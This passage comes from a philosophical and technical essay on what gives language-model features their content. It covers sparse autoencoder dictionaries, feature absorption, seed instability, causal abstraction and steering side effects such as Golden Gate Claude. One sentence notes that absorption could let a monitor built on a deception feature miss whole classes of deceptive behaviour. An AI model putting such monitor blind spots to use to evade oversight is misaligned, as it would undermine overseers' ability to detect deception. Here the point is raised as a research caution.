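| Summer | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Simple word models learn the strongest patterns in such a table. Apart from a pattern that treats all four seasons alike, the strongest are (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts spring with autumn, and (0, 1, 0, −1), which contrasts summer with winter. Multiplying the table by either pattern triples that pattern, whereas multiplying it by the remaining one, (1, −1, 1, −1), leaves that pattern unchanged. Using the two strong patterns as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons lie in order around a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including one among musical chords that produces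 the circle of fifths.

Karkada and colleagues then removed every sentence in which two months occur together, and the circle of months survived in word models of moderate size. They attribute this to the many other words, such as "snow", that also vary with the time of year and carry the same pattern. The relations that produce the circle therefore extend well beyond the twelve months. A molecularist could answer that a structure's origin need not fix its content, but would then need some other reason to prefer relations among the months.

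The symmetry is also a problem for any account that uses only relations within the group. If we renamed each day of the week as the next, so that Monday became Tuesday and Sunday became Monday, every relation of order and distance among the seven would still hold. So those relations can make a vehicle stand for a day of the week, but not for Monday rather than Tuesday. An account could solve this by adding the vehicle's causal link to the word "Monday", the kind of link atomists rely on, or by adding links to "weekend" and "work", which makes the group larger.

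On the most plausible molecularist account, the causal link determines which day is represented, and relations to the other six days make it a day. Suppose a model detects the word "Monday" but represents no other day, so it cannot work out what comes two days later. The molecularist would say that it represents only a word. An atomist would say that it represents Monday but knows very little about it, just as Fodor allowed that a child could have the concept *two* without the concept *prime*. The experiments on circles cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides expect the same behaviour from such a model.

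The molecularist reading is more attractive where a single SAE feature covers only part of a scale. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) describes features in Gemma 2 2B that divide up the depth of nested brackets. One is active at depth zero, another grows steadily more active with depth, and others peak at particular depths. A label such as "depth three" makes little sense without the rest of the scale. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) treats a whole structure of this kind, such as the number system, as a higher-level concept and a single number as a lower-level one. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports a structure with more dimensions than a circle, a sphere of star positions. Nobody knows how common any of these structures are. The study of bracket depth found no orderly family of features for the size of numbers, and Engels and colleagues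 could not explain why they had found so few interpretable structures.

### Which colour goes with which shape?

Suppose that a model has directions for red, blue, circle and square, and represents a scene by adding up the directions for whatever it contains. A red circle with a blue square gives

red + circle + blue + square

and a blue circle with a red square gives the same sum in a different order. The list of active features indicates that something is red and something is a circle, but not whether the circle is red. This is the binding problem. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who wrote about it in 2024 under the name "relational composition", argued that finding a network's features is incomplete without knowing how, or whether, the network combines them. A separate feature for "red circle" would be one way to combine them.

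The problem suggests that the smallest unit of content might be a whole proposition, something that can be true or false, such as *the circle is red*. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed what he calls propositional interpretability, which means explaining networks in terms of propositions and the attitudes a network takes towards them, such as belief and desire. The attitudes matter because a system that believes something dangerous has happened is very different from one that wants it to happen, even though a feature for danger might be active in both.

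Some of the best evidence for propositions inside a model comes from work by Feng and colleagues, which Tsvetkov, in *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, a paper still in draft, examines in detail. When a model reads "Bob lives in Peru" and "Alice lives in Laos", its activations for the four names are approximately

Bob + tag 1, Peru + tag 1, Alice + tag 2, Laos + tag 2

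where each tag is a further direction that marks which items belong together. A probe that reads both the names and the tags can recover who lives where.

Tsvetkov objects that this is only association. Giving two files the same folder label does not merge them into one file, and in her view the probe, not the model, assembles the proposition. She objects similarly to a probe that recovers the position of the pieces in the board game Othello, since the model might store a square's location and its colour separately. She thinks that to encode a proposition, the model would have to combine the parts into a single structure, for example by placing the vectors for "Bob", "lives" and "Peru" end to end.

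Part of this objection is too strict about how a proposition must be represented. The words of a printed sentence express a proposition together even though they remain separate on the page. If the model's later layers use the tags to answer questions about Bob, the model has combined the items in the way that matters for its behaviour, even without a single vector for the result. Tsvetkov's other point is harder to answer. The tags record that Bob and Peru go together, but no part of the representation stands for *living in*. The same tags would fit "Bob left Peru", so they do not yet amount to a proposition.

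Even if models encode propositions, "red" could still have content of its own. If propositions have parts with stable contents, we would expect some feature to contribute the same thing to *the circle is red* and *the square is red*. Binding therefore shows that a list of active features is an incomplete description of what a model represents, but it is much weaker evidence that the content of "red" depends on the content of "circle".

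### Many systems, one content

Jackman combines dependence with stable contents in a different way. He treats what a person means as a many-to-one function of all their beliefs, so different sets of beliefs can give the same meaning. He compares this to a student's final grade, which depends on every quiz but may stay the same when one score changes. Jackman calls a holist who accepts such a function "moderate" and uses "radical" for one who thinks that every difference in belief makes a difference in meaning.

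To say what the function might be, he uses the principle of charity, according to which a speaker's words refer to whatever makes the speaker's beliefs true as far as possible, with the deepest beliefs counting most. His example is someone who calls salamanders "lizards". Suppose, with invented weights, that two deep beliefs count 5 each: that lizards are reptiles, and that the speaker means the same by "lizard" as zoologists do. Each belief that a particular salamander is a lizard counts 1. If "lizard" refers only to lizards, both deep beliefs are true, for a score of 10. If it refers to lizards and salamanders, only the beliefs about particular salamanders are true, so nine of them give a score of 9. The speaker could therefore make nine such mistakes without changing what the word means.

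This view also offers an answer to the disjunction problem. Suppose feature 3,450 were sometimes active on Hebrew letters, but its effects on predictions and its links to other features all concerned Arabic. Interpreting the feature as "Arabic script" would then make more of the model's behaviour correct than interpreting it as "Arabic or Hebrew script", and the Hebrew activations would be errors. The feature's relations to the rest of the network would fix its content, but a small change in those relations would usually leave the content the same.

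Jackman's *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism* bases its argument on a distinction from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. A descriptive theory states what each word means, and a foundational theory explains why it means that. One can be an atomist about what words mean and a holist about why they mean it. A dictionary of feature labels could then list contents one at a time, each correct and fairly stable, even though no feature has its content independently.

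The distinction also gives holists another reply to the pet fish objection. If "brown" refers to brown things and "cow" to cows, "brown cow" refers to things that are both, regardless of how the two words got their references. Only a theory that identifies a word's meaning with its inferential role has to show that such roles combine. Jackman adds that Fodor's causal links don't combine either.

One objection is that this view is no longer holism about meaning. *Notes to Meaning Holism* suggests the name "metasemantic" holism for views on which the whole system determines contents, but not every change to the system alters them. The notes add that the usual arguments for holism assume a tight connection between meaning and use, so a holist who loosens that connection to keep contents stable may lose some of the reasons for being a holist. The name matters little for feature labels, but losing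 that support would matter because the moderate view would then need arguments of its own.

Charity is also hard to apply to a network. It starts from sentences that a speaker holds true, but it is unclear what a language model holds true or which of its commitments are deepest. Settling those questions would require something like the attitudes in Chalmers's programme. A researcher might instead count correct activations and predictions, as in the example of feature 3,450, but would have to justify how they weighted them.

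The most serious difficulty for the moderate view is that a model may be unable to refer to things in the world. Jackman expects stability mainly where contents are things that speakers share, such as elephants, because two people with different beliefs can still be talking about the same animals. If a content is just a state's role inside the system, any change in the role changes the content, as the radical view holds. It is disputed whether a model trained only on text can refer to elephants at all, so the moderate view gives reason to expect stable labels only to those who already think it can.

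Even then, stability would have limits. A student with 89.9% can move up a grade by gaining a tenth of a point, and the lizard example has a similar boundary at ten salamanders. Because the function assigns all the contents together, changing one can also change others. In Jackman's example, deciding that "cow" picks out animals by their genes rather than their ancestry would also affect "horse". A label that has stayed correct through many small changes to a model could therefore become wrong after the next one, and we couldn't tell from the label how close the boundary was.

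## Is there one correct way to divide activations into features?

Atomists, molecularists and holists disagree about what gives a feature its content, but all of them need to know which items in the network have content. Most research on features gets the list of these items from an SAE. Changing the SAE's size, its design or only its random starting weights produces a different list. If several lists serve equally well, "the model's feature for red" may be a product of the method rather than part of the model, much as the strips in Grindrod's analogy depend on where one cuts the page.

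In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if none of its features break down into smaller ones, as in Katz and Fodor's "atomic concepts". Leask and colleagues trace the hope for a canonical set to Bricken and colleagues, who conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain one.

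### Four coloured shapes, two dictionaries

Suppose a model represents red, blue, circle and square by the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The only inputs are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. The activation for each is the sum of its colour and shape directions, so a red circle gives (1, 0, 1, 0).

One dictionary could contain the four simple directions. Another could contain four composite ones, such as (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) for "red circle", which also has length 1. Both rebuild every input exactly:

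| | Simple dictionary | Composite dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features | red, blue, circle, square | red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square |
| Active for a red circle | "red" at 1 and "circle" at 1 | "red circle" at 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty | 2λ | 1.41λ |

We can't choose between the two dictionaries by reconstruction error. The composite one has a lower sparsity penalty and fewer active features. That makes it better by the SAE's loss, but it isn't evidence that the model represents a red circle as a single thing, since we built the activations in this example out of separate colours and shapes.

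More varied inputs would favour the simple dictionary. If the model also received plain red patches, with the activation (1, 0, 0, 0), the composite directions could not reconstruct that activation, because each direction includes a shape and strengths cannot be negative. But an SAE with room for eight directions could learn both sets and use the composite features for coloured shapes and the simple ones for patches, in which case its "red" feature would be inactive on every red circle.

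### What larger dictionaries add

Bricken and colleagues found that features change with the size of the dictionary. One of their features was active on base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It doesn't by itself rule out one correct set of features, because larger dictionaries might give finer detail until they reach features that can't be split further.

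Leask and colleagues tested this picture on eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error fell, the added feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the combined SAE now included it twice. In that case, they could replace the corresponding older features with the new one.

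Testing every combination would have taken too long, so as a shortcut, a feature counted as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this test, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE had no counterpart in the SAE half its size. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete and not just coarser.

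Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one, as "red circle" resembles both "red" and "circle". To split such features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 directions and used about four to reconstruct each original direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E.

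These parts do not define Einstein, since most of them also fit Max Planck. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it rebuilt, so the parts left out much of what distinguished the features. When a language model was given descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, but the task was fairly easy because the four wrong options were randomly chosen features.

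The parts closely resembled the features of an SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Two different methods therefore produced much the same coarse division, which suggests that the parts were not entirely arbitrary. The experiments are evidence against there being a single correct dictionary size. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries.

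### Holes in general features

Real SAEs can have features like the "red" feature that is inactive on red circles. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found a feature that was active on most tokens that start with "S" but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead.

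To find out what had happened to the "S", the researchers trained a probe for words that start with "S" and compared its direction with both features. The "short" feature pointed only about a fifth as much in the probe's direction as the general feature did, but was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Setting the "short" feature to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature did. When they first took the probe's direction out of the "short" feature, removing the feature had little effect.

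They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature replaces the general one on some inputs. It has the same cause as the composite shapes. The SAE can represent "short" with two active features, one for the letter and one for the word, or with a single feature that combines them. The sparsity penalty is lower for the single feature, so training favors absorption whenever one feature is present only if another is.

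Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause using artificial activations made from four features at right angles, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four directions recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the SAE's feature for the common one was inactive on exactly the inputs that contained both. So whether an SAE finds simple features depends on which features occur together in the data.

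Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and it was worse in larger and sparser ones. A label based on a feature's strongest examples would not reveal absorption, so someone who used a feature for deceptive behaviour as a monitor could miss whole classes of deception.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training to prevent it. A Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the smaller ones. For Gemma 2 2B the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all five:

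L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the first 2,048 features alone, x̂₂ the one from the first 6,144, and so on. Because the smallest dictionary has to rebuild the activation without help, its features cannot leave gaps for more specific features to fill. (The full loss has a further term that is standard in this kind of SAE.)

With 40 features active on average, the absorption rate was 0.05, down from 0.49 in a comparable SAE. One feature was enough for each first letter, while the other SAE spread the information over three. Reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

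This is good evidence that absorption comes from the training objective and not from the language model, but it doesn't show that the new dictionary is the correct one. With three colours and three shapes, a first level of six features would favour the simple dictionary, because six simple features can rebuild all nine coloured shapes and six composite ones cannot. But researchers choose the size of each level, and with a first level of nine, the composite features would fit too. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the nested design also does not guarantee that different training runs produce the same features.

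### Changing only the random seed

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by another number, called the seed. The seed is unrelated to the language model, so if a model had one natural division into features, we would hope that SAEs with different seeds would find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changing only the seed.

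The features in an SAE come in no particular order, so the researchers first had to match them. They used an algorithm that pairs the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize their average similarity. They ran it twice, once on the directions that the decoder adds up and once on the weights the encoder uses to detect each feature. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

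Paulo and Belrose found that two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When they compared nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap was smaller for SAEs with more features and larger for SAEs trained longer.

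TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with the original sparsity penalty. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its SAE training was robust to the seed, but Paulo and Belrose point out that such earlier results came from smaller SAEs with the original penalty.

Features without a close partner were harder to interpret on average than shared features, but many had clear labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.87 out of 1, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not a full list of the features the model uses.

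SAE runs may find different features for two reasons. The model may have many more features than any SAE has room for, so each run finds a different sample, or the runs may divide the same part of the activation space differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for the second explanation in a larger study across models, layers and SAE designs. The features that differed between runs lay together in lower-dimensional subspaces that recurred across runs.

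Two SAEs can learn sets of directions that span the same space but have no direction in common. In three dimensions, one SAE might learn (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another might learn (2, 2, 1)/3, (−2, 1, 2)/3 and (1, −2, 2)/3, which also have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. No direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 to any direction in the other, so none would count as shared.

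Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the features that do recur carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features had little effect individually, and most of them responded to rare surface forms of words. The low percentages are therefore less alarming, because they count a feature for a rare spelling the same as one that matters throughout a text. But a particular feature that someone wants to interpret may still be unstable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly warns that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

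Two SAEs can also meet the 0.7 threshold for shared features and still divide the inputs differently. In the example, "red" and "red circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The matching could pair "red" with "red circle", "blue" with "blue square", "circle" with "blue circle" and "square" with "red square", and all four would count as shared.

### Can causal experiments choose a division?

Perhaps the right features are the ones that play a part in the model's computation. Causal abstraction is a popular way to test this. Researchers propose a simple algorithm and check whether intervening on the network has the same effects as intervening on the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that this check means little unless researchers restrict how they match the network to the algorithm.

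One task is to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. If we copy this variable's value from a sentence with the opposite order, the algorithm's answer switches. To show that a network uses the same algorithm, researchers look for a part of its activation that has the same effect when they copy it from one sentence to the other.

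The part of an activation that corresponds to a variable in an algorithm may not be a set of neurons, so researchers first re-express the activation in new coordinates using a reversible function called an alignment map. The map is usually linear, much like a rotation. When Sutter and colleagues also allowed complex non-linear maps, they matched the algorithm perfectly to Pythia models that had random weights and could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

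They also proved that, under five assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network. The first is that the network gives every input a different activation. The activation then identifies the input, so the map can compute any variable of the algorithm from it. The second is that each layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. With both, the map can translate every intervention into one that produces the required answer. The other three are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task.

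The proof establishes only that such a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. It does not show that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. But the maps in their experiments worked on examples held back for testing, so the problem is not purely theoretical.

Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the trivial result, but the match is then evidence about the network only if the network encodes its variables linearly, which the experiment assumes. The restriction also doesn't settle which dictionary is right for the coloured shapes, because both are linear. Replacing "red circle" with "blue circle" changes the activation by (−1, 1, 0, 0), and so does replacing "red" with "blue". Any experiment that changes the colour this way will therefore have the same result under either description. If the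 model names colours without regard to shape, the simple dictionary gives a shorter explanation, which is a reason to prefer it. It needs one rule for "red", while the composite dictionary needs one for red circles and another for red squares.

### The case for representational atoms

Hu and colleagues think that activations do have fundamental units, which they call representational atoms, and that a suitable SAE can identify them. They define these atoms as a set of directions in which any two overlap only slightly and every activation is a sum of at most K directions from the set.

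They measure success with two scores, fidelity and stability. Fidelity is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction explains. Their stability score measures how well one can tell apart the atoms in a single dictionary, not whether the same atoms recur in another training run, so it does not conflict with Paulo and Belrose's results.

Hu and colleagues base their stability score on their limit on overlap, μ < 1/(2K − 1). Real dictionaries always contain some pairs of features that overlap too much and some inputs with too many active features. The score is therefore the largest fraction q of pairs and inputs they can keep, after leaving out the most extreme ones, with the limit still holding. A score of 1 would mean they left nothing out.

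Their own design, the BiJumpReLU SAE, lets strengths be positive or negative and ignores any that fall between two learned thresholds. On six combinations of language model and dataset, its fidelity was 95% to 97% and its stability was 98% to nearly 100%. TopK SAEs had fidelity of 87% to 92% on the same tests, but stability of only 39% to 54%. The new design also had the highest average fidelity and the highest average stability for two image generators.

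These results are good evidence that a few fairly distinct directions are enough to rebuild most of an activation. But near-perfect stability still leaves room for many exceptions. The dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had about 221,000 atoms, which form some 24 billion pairs, so its score of 99.78% on Wikipedia text leaves over 50 million pairs that may overlap more than the condition allows.

Even a perfect score would not establish that a dictionary is the only one. The coloured shapes make this plain:

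| | Simple dictionary | Composite dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most features active at once (K) | 2 | 1 |
| Largest overlap (μ) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Limit, 1/(2K − 1) | 1/3 | 1 |
| Condition met? | Yes | Yes |

The condition gives a red circle only one code within each dictionary, "red" plus "circle" in the first and "red circle" in the second. It does not compare the dictionaries. (The table uses the ordinary measure of overlap. On the adapted measure that Hu and colleagues prefer, the composite overlap comes to 1/4 within the space that those features span, so it passes there too.)

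They also prove a theorem about identifying atoms, but it doesn't fill this gap. The proof assumes that a particular dictionary generated the activations, sets the SAE's weights from that dictionary, and shows that, with suitable thresholds, the SAE reconstructs every activation. This means an SAE of this kind can express the atoms, but the theorem doesn't show that training would find them or rule out a different dictionary that would do just as well.

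The same construction works for both dictionaries in the example. For a red circle, the four simple features give readings of 1, 0, 1 and 0, and a threshold of 0.5 keeps only "red" and "circle". The composite features give 1.41 for "red circle", 0.71 for "red square" and "blue circle", and 0 for "blue square". A threshold of 1 keeps only "red circle", and the reconstruction is exact. Hu and colleagues train their SAEs with a penalty on total strength, so if the directions have length 1, their loss would be lower for the composite dictionary here.

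They also preferred compactness. For the comparison with HowNet's basic meanings, they used the smallest dictionary that scored above 0.99 on both measures, which had about 147,000 atoms for Gemma 2 2B. This preference is sensible, but it is an extra criterion, and it would not distinguish between two dictionaries of the same size.

Because most of HowNet's basic meanings took more than six atoms in that comparison, Hu and colleagues regard atoms as finer components from which models compose human concepts. Another explanation is splitting, in which atoms stand for narrower categories. That would explain why combinations did better than single atoms mainly by covering more of the entries that carry a given meaning, and why meanings with more entries tended to need more atoms. Atoms for dogs, birds and fish would together cover much of "animal", but none would be an ingredient of its meaning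 in the way that Katz and Fodor thought (Male) was an ingredient of "bachelor".

### What this means for content

A printed page can be divided into letters, words or sentences. None of these is the only correct division, but that doesn't make the text's meaning indefinite. Similarly, the two dictionaries for coloured shapes identify the same inputs as red and the same inputs as circles. Each can be translated into the other, since "red" is active exactly when "red circle" or "red square" is. They differ in which parts of the activation they treat as carrying this information.

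The evidence from SAEs is therefore mostly about vehicles. It seriously weakens the claim that one feature alone represents C, because another dictionary may have three features for C, or none. It has less effect on the claim that a feature responds to C, since that remains true of the feature however many other dictionaries there are.

Atomists can accept nearly all of this. The directions for "red" and "red circle" both exist in the activation space whether or not an SAE has found them, and each can have its own content if it has a suitable causal link to what it represents. But a very large number of directions will have some such link. An atomist who doesn't want to count all of them as representations has to add a condition, such as that the model uses the direction, and the SAE's loss does not test for that.

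Because of absorption, whether the "starts with S" feature is active on "short" depends on which other features the SAE's dictionary contains. But the probe could still read the first letter of "short" from the activation, and the model still used that information, so absorption alone is not evidence for molecularism or holism. To support holism, researchers would need to find a similar dependence within the language model.

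The choice of dictionary matters more for Grindrod's network of words and features, because the network's nodes depend on it. In the simple dictionary, "red" is a node at right angles to all the others, but the composite dictionary has no such node, and its "red circle" overlaps with "red square" and "blue circle". Distances between whole activations are the same under both dictionaries. A red circle's activation is 1.41 away from a red square's and 2 away from a blue square's. If a holist ties content to those distances, the label on a dictionary entry describes a region of the model's activation space, and it would matter much less which of several possible features an SAE learned there.

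## Can one concept be changed without changing others?

Researchers can strengthen or switch off a single feature, or overwrite a single fact, and then check what else changes in the model's behaviour. These experiments don't directly test holism, the view that concepts depend on one another for their content, because one feature can affect another without helping to determine what the other represents. Changing one concept may disturb many others or none, but neither result shows whether holism is true of them.

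### Causal and constitutive dependence

In chess, moving a rook can force the other player to move the king, so the king's position depends causally on the rook. The king's dependence on the rules of chess is constitutive, which means that the rules are part of what makes the piece a king. The rules mention other pieces, since a king is in check when an opposing piece could capture it, but no move in the game changes the rules.

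All three accounts of content allow one thought to depend causally on another. A thought of rain may lead to a thought of umbrellas even if each has its content independently of the other. Atomists deny only that one content partly constitutes the other.

Suppose an invented network has a feature for Morocco, whose strength is

g = ReLU(m + 0.5f − 3)

Here m is a signal from mentions of Morocco, and f is the strength of a feature for Arabic script. In an English recipe for pancakes, m and f are both 0, so g, the strength of the Morocco feature, is also 0. If a researcher fixes f at 10, g rises to 2, and the model may start to write about Morocco. This is a clear side effect, but an atomist can argue that the feature still means Morocco and that the researcher has activated it artificially.

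In a pancake recipe written in Arabic, f might be 5 and g would still be 0, so ablating the Arabic feature (switching it off) doesn't change the Morocco feature. A holist can reply that the connection with weight 0.5 is one of the relations that give the Morocco feature its content, and that the ablation left this connection in place.

Both experiments change how active the features are, but the three accounts differ on the connections between features. Even changing the weight of 0.5 would not settle the dispute. A holist would say that this slightly changed the Morocco feature's content, while an atomist would say that it did not, provided that mentions of Morocco still activated the feature. Side effects do show how many relations in a model content could depend on. If nearly every feature affects every other, it is harder for a molecularist to justify picking out a small group.

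### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In the best-known steering experiment, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. One of the 34 million features in one SAE was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to references in several languages and to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to say it was the bridge.

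Anthropic then let the public use a version of the model with this feature turned up for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the bridge came up in replies to most questions. Asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. If users asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably describe the bridge. Simon Willison, a programmer, reported in a blog post with the same title that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate", citing the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables".

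Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That is fair, since the researchers altered only one feature, but the effects on behaviour were very broad. The change also brought in the bridge's usual associations, including tolls, fog, cables and orange paint. The feature therefore acts through its ordinary connections to other things the model has learned. A holist may count those connections as part of the feature's content, while an atomist can say they are what the model knows about the bridge.

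Other interventions had more contained effects. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on computer functions that add numbers. They fixed it at five times its maximum while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model gave the output as 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The answer and the explanation changed together, as they should if the model had taken the function for addition. But a single prompt is weak evidence about how far the effect would spread elsewhere.

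The strength of these interventions limits what they can show about normal use. Templeton and colleagues asked another model to rate about 1,000 texts that activated the bridge feature, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clear match. Texts that activated it strongly scored well, but those that activated it more weakly included some about other landmarks and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the feature's label because the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge on this scale. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activations have the most influence on behaviour. Even so, an experiment at ten times the feature's maximum activation is only weak evidence of what the feature does at its usual strength.

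### How far steering spreads

Changing one concept can shift the reading of an unrelated one, because the directions that represent them can overlap. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.1. Steering by adding 10 units of the first raises the reading along the second by 1, whatever the two represent. If an activation is 5 units of the second direction, ablating the first, which removes the activation's component along it, lowers the reading along the second only from 5 to 4.95. Strong steering can therefore have much larger side effects than ablation.

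Ablation results are also hard to interpret. Ablating units may leave other concepts intact only because other units carry the same content, as with the 37 airplane units in ResNet. It may also disrupt other concepts because the ablated units serve several purposes, as with the neurons that Llama uses both for ordinary sums and for working out days of the week.

The most systematic measurements of side effects come from Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They studied 67 behaviours, such as being concise or admitting uncertainty, in three language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. To get a steering direction for each behaviour, they subtracted the average activation on prompts that suppress the behaviour from the average on prompts that express it. About 50 of these directions worked in each model.

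They then steered each model on 96 prompts at five strengths, all low enough for the text to stay coherent. Another language model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The side effect of steering one behaviour on another was the average change in the second behaviour's score as the strength increased.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects on average for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. The number of side effects varied by behaviour. In the smallest model, steering towards taking the initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent affected 9.

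Side effects were thus common, but a single pattern, largely a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, explained about 64% of the variation. More elaborate replies score higher for both depth of explanation and initiative, which is a poor reason to think that the *concept* of initiative depends on the concept of explanation. However, about half of the significant effects remained after the researchers removed this pattern.

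Two further results are evidence against treating the side effects as relations of meaning. Behaviours with similar written descriptions were hardly more likely to affect each other, with a rank correlation of 0.07 to 0.10. And among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity between two directions is symmetric, so it can't predict these opposite effects, and the best measure of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Nearness in activation space is a poor guide to what a direction does, which is a problem for a holist who ties content to nearness. A holist who ties content to causal links could say that the relations in the model differ from those among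 the English words, so the labels are loose translations.

Ong and colleagues used directions derived from contrasting prompts, not SAE features, and behaviours are broader than most concepts. The scores also depend on the model that assigned them. A second model gave very similar scores, but human raters reproduced the first model's ordering on only four of fifteen behaviours.

*SteeringSafety* (2025) measured how steering affected safety tests that it was not meant to change. Of 990 scores, 515 got worse, 343 improved and 132 did not change. These counts include very small changes, so the 858 changes may not all matter. But when the researchers squared each change, which gives large changes more weight, harmful changes made up 84.3% of the total. Harmful changes were therefore more common and larger on average.

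### Do two steered features add up?

If features were fully independent controls, steering two of them together would produce the sum of their separate effects. Overlap between their directions can prevent this. In *ORBIT* (2026), the directions for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine similarity of −0.45 at one layer, and those for "casual" and "empathetic" had a similarity of 0.46. If we add "concise" and "expert" at strength 1 each, they partly cancel, and the total change along either direction is only 0.55. If we do the same with "casual" and "empathetic", they reinforce each other, and the change along either direction is 1.46, which is more than intended.

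These figures describe what goes into the model, and later layers may not add the effects either. For example, the invented Morocco feature has a threshold of 3, so two signals that each contribute 2 have no effect separately, but together they total 4 and raise the feature to 1. If effects failed to add in this way, that would show that the signals interact causally, which atomists allow.

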